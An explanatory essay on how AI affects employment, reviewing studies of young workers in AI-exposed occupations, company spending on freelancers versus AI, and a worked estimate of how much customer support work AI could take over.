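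Connecting calls was most of a telephone operator's job, so a single machine could replace operators. Goldfarb, Gans and Agarwal's *Automation versus augmentation* describes that machine, an automatic switch that Almon Strowger invented in the 19th century. People later made far more calls, but the occupation still disappeared because calls no longer needed an operator. The demand formula works only while each unit of output requires some human work.

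Replacing the operators still took a long time. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) found that the telephone company AT&T had organised its whole business around the operators, so it first had to adapt the technology and the company to each other. Even then, automatic switching paid off only in larger markets. Software is much faster to install than telephone exchanges, but a company that uses AI may also have to reorganise its work.

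The usual example of a failed forecast is from 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that US regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, yet the country has a shortage of radiologists. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, which also includes comparing them with the patient's history, deciding how urgent they are, discussing them with other doctors and signing the report.

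Demand helps explain the shortage too. The population is ageing, and some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month. A radiologist who saves an hour with AI can use it to read scans already waiting. According to AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*, average pay for radiologists rose by 6.6% in 2025, which suggests employers were competing for them.

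This doesn't show that AI created jobs for radiologists. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that there were 31,960 in May 2023, with a margin of error of about 10%, so the newer figure of 32,450 isn't clear evidence of growth. Training a radiologist also takes many years, which limits how quickly their number can rise even when hospitals want more. Without AI, the shortage might have been worse, and hospitals might have tried to hire even more radiologists.

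Hinton wrongly assumed that an AI able to read scans could do a radiologist's whole job. But the evidence from the past ten years comes from AI that helps with parts of the work under a doctor's supervision, not from AI that can examine a scan, take the patient's history into account and issue a report that a hospital will accept without a radiologist's signature. If hospitals adopted such a system, the month-long backlogs would give them a reason to use it more, and the current shortage of radiologists would do little to protect their jobs.

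## Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI

Nobody can observe how many radiologists US hospitals would employ today if they had never had AI. The same is true of every occupation, so economists use a comparison group, usually similar workers in jobs where AI can do very little.

### How the comparison works

Researchers usually rank occupations by exposure, often with the 2023 task ratings, and divide them into fifths. They then compare employment before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT:

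gap = (exposed employment after / before) / (less exposed employment after / before) − 1

If AI is the only thing that affected the two groups differently, the gap measures its effect on one group relative to the other. It doesn't measure how many jobs were lost. Suppose each group would have employed 100 young people without AI, but ten of those in the exposed group find work in the other group instead. The gap is then 90 / 110 − 1, or −18%, even though all 200 still have jobs.

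The years after 2022 are a bad time for such a comparison because other changes also affected office work. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) lists several. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates steeply in March 2022. Technology companies ended their pandemic hiring spree. A US tax change required companies to deduct software developers' salaries over five years instead of at once, and remote work changed the kinds of jobs beginners start in.

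To rule out causes other than AI, researchers can leave out technology firms, compare occupations that are equally sensitive to interest rates, or compare exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firm. They can also check whether employment in the two groups was already diverging before ChatGPT's release, in which case something else must have started the divergence.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

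The best-known study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), uses records from the payroll company ADP. It estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to other jobs, while that of experienced workers had held steady. The economists' August 2026 update covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026.

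Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the more exposed occupations therefore fell by 19% relative to the rest (0.89 / 1.10 − 1). Total employment in this age group fell by only about 2%, because growth in the less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline. Experienced workers had no comparable relative decline. Across all ages, employment grew by 6% in the whole sample and by 4% in the most exposed fifth.

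In the simple comparison above, the gap widened by four percentage points in 11 months, from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. The successive headline figures of 13%, 16% and 19% exaggerate how fast the gap has grown since the first version, because the first two come from a statistical model that allows for changes at each firm and the third comes from the simple comparison.

This gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. The share of young workers leaving their jobs fell in both groups, by at least as much in the exposed group. Base pay followed similar trends in both, but the data exclude bonuses and company stock, which can be a large part of pay in exposed occupations.

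The best evidence that AI is involved comes from sorting occupations by how people use Claude in them. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of automated use was associated with about 10% lower employment among 22- to 25-year-olds, and the link weakened with age. Augmentation was not associated with such a decline, and among workers in their forties it was associated with slightly higher employment. It's hard to see why interest rates would produce this pattern. Bick and colleagues showed that classifying work from chat records often puts it in the wrong occupation, but random errors of this kind would usually weaken a pattern rather than create one.

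Education is a more serious problem for the study. Among firms with records going back to 2018, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18% behind the least exposed fifth. The gap stays at 18% after adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates and drops to 15% after adjusting for remote work. After adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation, it drops to 9% and is barely distinguishable from zero.

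The market for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the pandemic's disruption of their schooling, and exposed occupations may have suffered because they employ so many graduates. Alternatively, AI may be good at the kind of written-down knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The data can't easily separate these explanations, since graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. But even in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed ones, which favours the second explanation.

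The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 2% relative to the least exposed fifth in the survey, and 13% in the ADP data. The 2% gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In professional, information and financial services, the gap is 21% to 23% in both sources. The results differ mainly in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. The ADP firms are also larger than average, and some young people may have found work at employers outside the ADP sample. The 19% figure is therefore better evidence about large employers of office workers than about the whole country.

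In their own summary, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that they can't yet say definitively whether AI caused the change.

### Other evidence on young workers

Government records of US employers and their workers also show a decline. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) groups 22- to 24-year-olds by industry and state instead of occupation. According to its abstract, employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because hiring dropped suddenly and stayed low. The paper attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to interest rates. The drop in hiring came almost too soon for AI to explain it, since few firms had tried giving a beginner's work to a chatbot in early 2023. Because the records don't include occupations, they can't show whether an insurance company, for example, hired fewer claims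 clerks or fewer receptionists.

*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) avoids the problem of people moving to other jobs by studying graduates. It scored each college major by the exposure of the occupations its recent graduates worked in. Among new graduates of the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because graduates went into lower-paying sectors, according to the Census Bureau's page for the paper. This may explain why pay trends in the ADP data hardly differ between exposed and less exposed jobs. If a graduate who wanted to be an analyst works in a shop instead, that graduate loses income, but the analysts who were hired earn what they would have earned anyway.

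France may have a similar pattern. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) reports an apparent slowdown in the employment of young workers. It adds that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms still make only modest use of AI.

### Exposed jobs were weakening before ChatGPT

Frank and colleagues measured the risk of unemployment in 22 broad groups of occupations, using monthly US claims for unemployment benefits from January 2015 to October 2025. Workers in groups exposed to AI, such as programmers and office staff, normally have a much lower risk than workers in less exposed groups, such as construction. The gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT launched, and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. In the most exposed occupations, the risk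 rose before the launch and then levelled off.

The shrinking advantage also follows interest rates closely. When the researchers let interest rates affect exposed occupations differently from others, they found almost no additional effect from the period after ChatGPT's launch. Without that adjustment, AI appeared to have a large effect.

They found similar timing among graduates in more than ten million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 got a smaller share of the most exposed jobs than earlier classes had, and the shortfall started before ChatGPT's release. These classes also got a smaller share of well-paid jobs in general, so the problem probably wasn't specific to work that AI can do. After the release, graduates whose courses had covered more AI-exposed skills found work slightly faster, though one would expect them to take longer if AI had made those skills worthless.

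However, benefit claims are a poor way to detect the effect that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report. People who have never had a job usually can't claim, so claims barely change if firms stop hiring beginners. The graduate data would show a drop in hiring, but they include only jobs that started by December 2024, before AI agents came into wide use.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed occupations were on a different path before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed fifth between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, only reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 came afterwards, while interest rates stopped rising and then fell. A correction of earlier over-hiring should have ended once relative employment returned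 to its old level.

This answers the over-hiring explanation well, but the interest-rate explanation less well. The ADP study's measure of interest-rate sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss what happened to office work after 2022.

Frank and colleagues respond that the gap widened steadily, without a jump at the launch, which fits a cause that was already present. They also cite research at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that found job advertisements for junior and senior staff in highly exposed occupations fell at similar rates, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a decline only among the young. But AI also improved gradually, so a steady widening is only weak evidence against AI as the cause. The early timing makes AI an unlikely cause of the weakness in 2022, but it is much weaker evidence about 2025 and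 2026, when AI could do far more and the gap kept growing.

### Denmark's comparison of firms that use AI with firms that don't

Exposure scores describe what AI could do in an occupation, whether or not a particular employer uses it. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) tested the effects of actual use more directly. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, office clerks and customer support specialists. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, and compared workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that hadn't.

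The researchers found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and their estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. They also found no effect among people who used chatbots every day or among those who reported large productivity gains. About 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some had new tasks because of AI, such as checking its output or writing rules for its use.

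Denmark also had a decline in young people's employment in several of these occupations, as in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbots didn't reduce their share of young workers any more than other workplaces did. The largest reduction consistent with the data is a third of a percentage point. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so these workplaces could have lowered the overall share by at most

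0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

The share actually fell by about 0.6 points, from around 8%, so encouragement by employers could explain less than a quarter of the decline.

This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the early decline, because it shows whether the employers who adopted AI are the ones who cut back on beginners. It would still miss some effects. If a shop writes its own advertisements with a chatbot, an advertising agency may hire fewer beginners without using AI itself. An employer may also leave posts empty because it expects AI to do the work soon. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment that makes the second possibility less likely. Employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of what it could automate but didn't change their hiring plans.

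The contrast between the workplaces was also limited, because about 40% of workers had used chatbots on the job even where employers did nothing to promote them. The records end in December 2024, so the study measured the effect of employees using chatbots, not of agents that can finish a long task alone.

### National studies that find no broad effect

A Yale Budget Lab analysis dated 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations hadn't clearly followed the spread of AI either. Results like these make it unlikely that AI has already removed a large share of all office jobs, but they can't rule out a substantial effect on a small group of workers.

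*Rethinking Automation Risk* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, scores occupations by how well their work matches what people do with Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant. Occupations with high scores gained jobs and pay between 2019 and 2024. The paper also finds that employment over the same period did worse in occupations that Frey and Osborne had earlier rated at high or moderate risk of automation than in those they had rated at low risk.

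Growth in exposed occupations shows that AI didn't cause a collapse, but the occupations might have grown faster without it. The period also includes the pandemic, which favoured jobs that people could do from home and hurt many of the service jobs that Frey and Osborne had rated at high risk of automation. A comparison of two years that far apart can't separate the pandemic's effects from those of AI, and it can't detect a decline in young workers' employment if older workers' employment grew.

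### Companies that replaced freelancers with AI

Company spending records give a more direct view of substitution, because they show what the same firm pays for people and for AI. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) used data from his employer, Ramp, which handles company cards and bills. He selected firms that bought work on freelance platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr in the first half of 2022, and followed them until the third quarter of 2025. He measured AI spending as payments to OpenAI and Anthropic.

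The platforms' share of total spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14%, while the share going to the two AI companies rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that paid for freelancers in the second quarter of 2022 paid for none three years later.

These totals alone don't show that AI replaced anyone. A firm might have stopped using freelancers because its business was slow and bought AI for some other purpose. Stevens therefore compared firms by how much they had depended on freelancers before ChatGPT, expecting the most dependent ones to have the most to gain from AI. He then calculated

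AI spending per dollar of labour cut = rise in the AI share / fall in the freelance share

Among firms that had spent at least 75% of their money on the platforms, the freelance share of spending fell by 15 percentage points relative to the least dependent firms, and the AI share rose by 0.8 points. Stevens puts the ratio at $0.03 of AI spending for each dollar of labour, although dividing these two rounded figures gives about $0.05. For firms that had spent between 50% and 75% on freelancers, the ratio was $0.30. He thinks the true figure is probably between $0.03 and $0.30.

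On these estimates, a firm that cut $100,000 of freelance work would have added between $3,000 and $30,000 of AI spending. But it may also have paid engineers to set the AI up, or bought AI from Google or Microsoft, and the study counts neither. Some of the work may also have just ended. A company that spends 75% of its money on freelancers in a single quarter may be in the middle of an unusual project, and its freelance spending would probably have fallen anyway. Stevens notes that these firms spent more on freelancers in late 2021 than in the months he used as a baseline, which may be a sign of this.

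The ratio would be a poor basis for an economy-wide estimate even if it were exact. The data come from firms that had already chosen to buy short, clearly described jobs from freelancers, and could stop at any time. Employees have other duties and are harder to dismiss. The data also omit anyone a company hired to work with AI, and any work that freelancers found elsewhere. Stevens warns that total demand for labour could rise even while individual firms replace people.

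### Counting layoffs that companies blame on AI

Frank and colleagues note that companies blame AI for a growing share of the job cuts they announce. Measuring AI's effect by adding up those cuts relies on the reasons employers choose to give.

A count of job cuts that employers attribute to AI could be too high, because employers have reasons to blame AI for cuts with other causes. Investors may prefer to hear that a company is modernising than that its sales are falling or that it hired too many people in 2021. Critics call this practice of blaming AI "AI washing". In France, the first redundancies attributable to AI were mainly in finance and IT, according to DG Trésor, but employers sometimes used AI as a cover for other reasons.

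The count could also be too low. A company that fears bad publicity can describe cuts made because of AI as a reorganisation, and one that lays people off without giving a reason isn't counted. More importantly, a count of layoffs leaves out people who were never hired. Gizmodo reports that PwC's global chairman said the accounting firm had dropped a plan to hire 100,000 people by 2026 because it now had AI, though his explanation is no easier to check than a reason given for layoffs. Gizmodo also describes an Irish government report that found employers had adjusted to AI mainly through their hiring decisions.

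### Why these findings can all be true

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they measure different people, different kinds of contact with AI and different outcomes, and their data end at different times:

| Study | People or firms | How it measures AI | Main outcome | Data end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US employees, by age | Task ratings and Claude use | Employment | June 2026 |
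| Tucker | US workers aged 22 to 24 | Exposure of their industry and state | Hiring and employment | Mid-2025 |
| Frank and colleagues | US benefit claimants and graduates | Task ratings | Unemployment and first jobs | October 2025 (claims); December 2024 (jobs) |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers in 11 occupations | Actual use and employers' encouragement | Pay, hours and employment | December 2024 |
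| *Rethinking Automation Risk* | Whole US occupations | Match with Copilot use | Employment and pay | 2024 |
| Stevens | Firms that bought freelance work | Payments to OpenAI and Anthropic | Spending on freelancers | September 2025 |

An occupation can grow even when employment among its young workers falls sharply, if they are a small share of its workforce. Suppose an exposed occupation has 1,000 workers, of whom 80 are aged 22 to 25. If the number of young workers falls by 11% and the number of older ones grows by 5%, the occupation loses 9 young workers and gains 46 older ones, so total employment rises by 3.7%. If the number of young workers had instead grown by 10%, as it did in less exposed jobs, the occupation would have had about 17 more workers, or 1.6%. A study of whole occupations could easily miss a difference that small, although it would matter a great deal to people looking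 for their first job.

The same events can also produce different results depending on how a study measures AI. If every employer in an exposed occupation cuts hiring equally, comparing occupations shows a decline, but comparing employers that use AI with those that don't shows no difference. This is roughly what happened in Denmark. The same pattern would appear if interest rates had caused the cuts, or if AI had affected firms through their customers.

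Timing may explain some of the remaining disagreement. The Danish and Chicago data end in 2024, before the ADP gap reached its present size. The Banque de France, France's central bank, surveyed about 7,000 firms in early 2026 and found that they still expected larger effects to come. According to Genre and Parpais, two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees already used generative AI, and firms expected it to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

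A better test would follow individual firms' AI use and hiring through 2026. The Danish data link the two but end too early. The ADP data are recent enough, but ADP removes the firms' names, so researchers can't match the firms to records of AI use. For now, Brynjolfsson and colleagues can only compare states. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell furthest, by about 19%, in the states with the most Claude use relative to the size of the workforce. Those states may also have more of the technology companies that over-hired during the pandemic, so this comparison can't isolate AI's effect either.

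## A worked assessment of one occupation: customer support agents

Customer service representatives make a good test of the whole method, because researchers have studied AI both as their assistant and as their replacement. O*NET OnLine puts their number in the United States at 2,814,000 in 2024, with median pay of $21.53 an hour in 2025, and gives a projection that their number will fall by 2034. An assessment of the occupation takes seven steps:

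1. List the tasks and the working time each one takes.
2. Set the standard that the result of each task has to meet.
3. Find out how often current AI meets that standard in tests.
4. Judge whether AI would do as well in daily service.
5. Subtract the time people spend checking, and the cost of the errors they miss.
6. Work out what is left for people to do.
7. Estimate how demand responds.

This example uses an imaginary online retailer with 100 agents, who each work 40 hours a week and answer customers by chat, email and phone. The working hours, checking times and error rates are illustrative, and a real employer would replace them with its own.

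### The tasks and the standard for each

O*NET lists 13 tasks for the occupation. One, reviewing the terms of insurance policies, doesn't apply to a retailer. The other 12 include answering questions, taking orders and payments, keeping records, settling complaints, referring difficult cases to other departments and selling additional products.

The main entry is too broad to assess as it stands. It begins "Confer with customers by telephone or in person" and covers giving information, taking orders, cancelling accounts and noting complaints, but it doesn't mention chat. AI handles written messages much better than phone calls, so the retailer needs to count the two separately. Every worker who answered O*NET's questionnaire makes or takes phone calls daily.

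O*NET does not report what share of their time agents spend on each of these tasks. An employer can get most of these figures from phone systems and chat software, which record how long each contact lasts, and can ask agents to log the rest for a week or two.

The standard should describe a result that the retailer would accept from an agent. An order change is acceptable if the agent changes the right order correctly and within the company's rules, and the customer shouldn't need to ask again. A record is good enough if a colleague can take over the case without asking the customer to repeat everything. A refund is correct if a supervisor who read the whole file would have approved it.

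Human agents often miss such standards too, so a retailer that demands a perfect record from AI would be expecting more than its own staff achieve. In the Alibaba experiment described in *Generative AI in Action*, customers came back about the same issue within three days after 38% of chats with human agents.

### How often AI resolves a contact in tests

The most relevant tests are the τ-bench family. One AI model plays a customer with a goal, such as exchanging a jigsaw puzzle and correcting an address. The AI agent under test has to find out what the customer wants, follow the company's rules and make the changes in a database. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) used 278 of these tasks, from retail, air travel and telecoms, to compare written service with phone service. An attempt succeeded only if the database ended in the correct state and the agent had told the customer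 what they needed to know.

OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks by text. Three voice systems, from OpenAI, Google and xAI, completed 31% to 51% when the caller spoke clearly in an American accent and never interrupted, and 26% to 38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions.

An AI voice agent can fail before it reaches the customer's problem. If it mishears the customer's name and then the spelling, it can't find the account. Accents alone made xAI's system score 38% lower than it did under good conditions, but they hardly affected Google's. Ray and colleagues also reviewed 91 failures and traced 79% to 90% of them to the voice agent, so flaws in the simulated caller explain few of them.

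These systems date from August 2025 to February 2026, and current ones are probably better. The tests also have faults. According to *J-tau* (2026), τ-bench still contains some tasks that nobody can solve or that have more than one right answer, and its way of combining scores overrates some models. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated customers with real people on 165 of the tasks and found that the two groups behave differently. Real customers may also be unpleasant or angry, and 42% of representatives in O*NET's survey said they deal with such people every day.

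### From the test to daily service

Employers pay agents for their time, so the share of contacts AI resolves can overstate how much of the work it takes over. Suppose the retailer's agents each answer 100 written messages a week, which takes them ten hours. AI resolves 85 of these, the easy ones that would take a person five minutes each. The other 15 take nearly 12 minutes each. AI has then resolved 85% of the messages but taken over only about 70% of the work.

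Ordinary messages are often simpler than the benchmark's tasks, many of which combine several requests, but real customers are less predictable. If these differences roughly cancel out, 70% is a reasonable starting figure for the retailer's written work. For phone calls, 30% is within the range that Ray and colleagues measured under realistic conditions.

Resolution rates from companies that already use AI would be better evidence, but they depend on what each company counts as resolved. If a company counts every chat in which the customer leaves without asking for a person, it includes customers who gave up. A stricter measure would follow customers for several days across chat, email and phone, as Alibaba did for repeat contacts about the same issue.

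In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in the first month, doing work equivalent to that of 700 full-time agents. It also reported 25% fewer repeat inquiries. But in May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again so that customers could always reach a person. Because it also kept the AI assistant, the rehiring suggests that Klarna had cut human support too far, but it is only weak evidence that AI couldn't handle the simple chats.

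Klarna may not be typical. DMG Consulting, which advises contact centres, cites a December 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner in which only 20% of customer service leaders had reduced headcount because of AI. Gartner also predicts that half of the companies that cut customer service staff will rehire by 2027.

### The hours AI would save

The table shows one agent's week. The success rate is the share of working hours for which AI produces an acceptable result, and the checking time includes time spent writing instructions. The delegation formula gives the hours saved as the success rate times the working hours, minus the checking time.

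| Work | Hours per week | Success rate | Checking time (hours) | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions and orders | 10 | 70% (from the τ-bench result) | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Phone questions and orders | 12 | 30% (from *τ-Voice*) | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Complaints, refunds and disputed bills | 8 | 40% (illustrative) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Records and forms | 5 | 90% (illustrative) | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Follow-up messages and checks | 2 | 80% (illustrative) | 0.2 | 1.4 |
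| Referrals, sales and suggested improvements | 3 | 0% (illustrative) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | | 3.9 | 16.0 |

AI saves 16 hours, or 40% of the week, before accounting for undetected errors. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists typical failures of AI service agents, including wrong information, broken company rules, unfinished transactions and misunderstood requests. Customers may not notice a wrong answer about the return deadline until they try to return something.

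Suppose an agent handles 200 contacts a week: 100 written messages, 80 calls and 20 complaints. If AI makes serious unnoticed errors in an extra 2% of contacts compared with a person, that adds four errors a week. Correcting them at 45 minutes each takes three hours, which reduces the saving to 13 hours, or about a third of the week.

Two of the assumptions are particularly uncertain. Voice systems may have improved a lot since February 2026, and nobody outside the retailer knows its error rate. This table shows how many hours AI saves, out of 40, as both of them change:

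| Success rate on phone calls | 1% extra errors | 2% extra errors | 5% extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 12.7 | 11.2 | 6.7 |
| 30% | 14.5 | 13.0 | 8.5 |
| 70% | 19.3 | 17.8 | 13.3 |

The answer ranges from 17% to 48% of the week, with nothing else in the calculation changed. With 5% extra errors, even a phone system that succeeds 70% of the time saves little more than the original estimate. A retailer that wants a better forecast should therefore focus on measuring errors, for instance by having experienced agents recheck a few hundred contacts one week after they end.

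Vendors promise larger savings. LimeChat, an Indian company that sells AI service agents, told Reuters that its clients need 80% fewer workers to handle 10,000 monthly queries (The Jakarta Post, 2025). For the retailer's written messages alone, an 80% saving would require a 90% success rate with no extra errors. That is plausible for a shop whose customers mostly ask where their parcel is. The same saving across the agent's whole week would require AI to succeed at almost every phone call and complaint, and at nearly everything else except the referrals, sales and suggestions.

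### The remaining work and the demand for it

Saving 13 hours leaves each of the retailer's current agents with 27 hours of work a week. Phone calls, complaints and fixing AI's errors take up 18 of those hours, or 68%. Calls and complaints used to take up half the week. The job has become harder and probably more unpleasant, because agents get fewer quick, friendly messages between difficult cases.

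If customers contact the retailer as often as before, it needs 68 agents instead of 100. The demand formula gives 82 agents if the elasticity is 0.5 and the cost of service falls as fast as the work speeds up. The elasticity would have to be 1 for the retailer to keep all 100.

An elasticity that high seems unlikely for a single retailer. Customers contact it about problems such as missing parcels, and cheaper service doesn't cause more of those problems. Contacts might still rise if shorter queues attract some customers who would otherwise have given up, or if the retailer starts answering the phone at weekends.

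By contrast, an outsourcing company, which sells customer service to other firms, can use lower prices to win work from competitors or from clients that used to do it themselves.

### What happened when agents received AI suggestions

The retailer's estimate assumes that AI handles many contacts alone. In the best-known study of customer support, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), AI only suggested replies, and people decided what to send. The study followed 5,172 support agents at a large company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat.

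A separate firm that makes customer support software built the assistant on GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, and trained it on past conversations, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. The assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Only two people could run the training sessions, so the agents' company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, and agents in the same team got it at different times. The researchers looked at how each agent's work changed after getting the tool, and compared this with the work of agents who didn't have it yet or never got it. Managers chose who went first, so this wasn't a fully randomised experiment, but a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

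Agents using the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. Their chats, which had averaged 43 minutes, became 3.7 minutes shorter, and they handled more chats at once. The share of chats they resolved (82% beforehand) and customer satisfaction hardly changed.

The less experienced and less skilled agents gained about 30%. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly. During software outages, agents who had used the assistant still worked faster than before they got it, which suggests they had learned from it. The 2023 version of *Generative AI at Work* reported gains of 14% on average and 34% for beginners, and people still quote these figures.

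A 15% gain in issues per hour means the same number of issues takes 13% fewer hours. This is well below the retailer's 33%, as expected when a person has to take part in every chat. The model was also far weaker than current ones, and the questions were much harder than most questions about parcels.

An AI assistant may save little time on short, simple chats. In early 2024, 5,940 Alibaba agents with less than a year's experience took part in a trial of one. Access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1%, and using it shortened them by an estimated 4.1%, or about 19 seconds. A chatbot had already tried to solve each problem before it reached an agent, and agents could often use standard replies. When an agent has to wait for a seller to approve a refund, diagnosing the problem faster doesn't help much.

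Neither study measured how many agents the companies later employed. If beginners perform better, a company could hire more of them, or it could use the same system to answer customers without them.

If the retailer did want fewer agents, it could probably avoid dismissing anyone. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond cite industry estimates that 60% of contact centre agents leave each year. At that rate, a company that stopped replacing leavers would shrink from 100 agents to 68 in about half a year.

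### Call centre jobs around the world and in the Philippines

Employment figures cover both companies that use AI heavily and companies that hardly use it. In October 2026 the workforce data firm Revelio Labs estimated that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The firm's *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that headcount fell year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without a year-over-year fall. The decline began in high-income countries at about the time AI chatbots spread.

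The comparison with other office work makes AI a more likely cause. Before ChatGPT, call centre employment in middle-income countries moved in line with employment in other office and administrative work. Since then it has stalled or fallen, while other office work has kept growing. A general slowdown would probably have hurt both. But companies could have other reasons to cut call centre jobs in particular, such as better websites that leave customers with fewer questions.

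If every call centre had made the same saving as the retailer and demand had not changed, employment would have fallen by about a third. A fall of 5.3% would result if about one in six had done so. The true share of call centres could be higher if the number of contacts has grown, or lower if the fall has other causes.

Job advertisements in the United States are also weak. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* reports that advertisements for customer service jobs are about 10% below their pre-pandemic level, while those for all jobs are above theirs.

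The Philippines, one of the largest exporters of call centre work, still reports job growth. Its industry association counted 1.68 million workers in contact centres and related business services in 2025, about 60,000 more than in 2024 (Ayeng, 2026, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*). The association's president said the increase counters the idea that AI displaces jobs.

Both figures can be right, because work can move to the Philippines while the total number of jobs falls. Suppose an American company employs 100 agents at home. With AI, it needs only 67, and it moves 27 of those jobs to Manila. The United States loses 60 jobs, the Philippines gains 27, and the worldwide total falls by 33.

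AI may even encourage such moves. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that the assistant improved agents' English, especially outside the United States. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that labour becomes easier to trade between countries when language barriers fall. An earlier tool that translated eBay listings raised exports through the site by 17.5%.

The two counts also cover different work and different periods. The Philippine figure is for a single year and includes workers who provide accounting, human resources and other business services to foreign clients, so a company can lose phone agents and still grow. The association also has an interest in reporting growth, though its 4% figure would have to be far off for employment to have fallen.

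The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) adds that hiring might have been stronger without AI, and the Philippine figures fit this. Revenue rose 6.9% in 2025 and employment rose 4%, so revenue per worker rose about 3%. Ammachchi (2026), in *The Philippine Paradox*, attributes the gap between revenue and employment growth partly to automation and partly to contracts that pay for results instead of hours.

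In July 2026 the association for the wider outsourcing industry cut its 2028 employment forecast from 2.5 million to between 1.85 and 2.14 million. The industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, so the lower figure would mean a decline. But the old target would have required growth of 9.6% a year, as The Straits Times points out, so the cut partly corrects an unrealistic plan. American proposals to discourage companies from moving call centres abroad are another reason for caution in attributing the cut to AI.

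People who leave call centres in middle-income countries often cannot get the jobs that are growing. Revelio Labs found that only 10.8% of those who change jobs move into technical support, customer success (helping business clients get value from a product), or software and data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

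### An occupation that O*NET describes poorly

O*NET's entries for customer service are broad, but an employer can split them into recognisable pieces of work. AI research is much harder to split this way. The closest occupation in O*NET is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first of its 15 tasks is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI argues in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) that this could describe almost everything an AI engineer does. Nobody can set a useful standard for such a broad task or test whether AI meets it.

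Most of the effort for an occupation like this goes into the first step. Epoch AI's researchers used earlier studies and brainstorming to write their own list of more than 60 tasks, grouped into six categories that follow the course of a research project. One category covers monitoring training runs, keeping large computing clusters working and keeping finished models available to users.

They split a task whenever AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. OpenAI's agents, for instance, were much better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves models, so a single entry for both would hide the difference. The retailer's phone calls and written messages need separate rows for the same reason.

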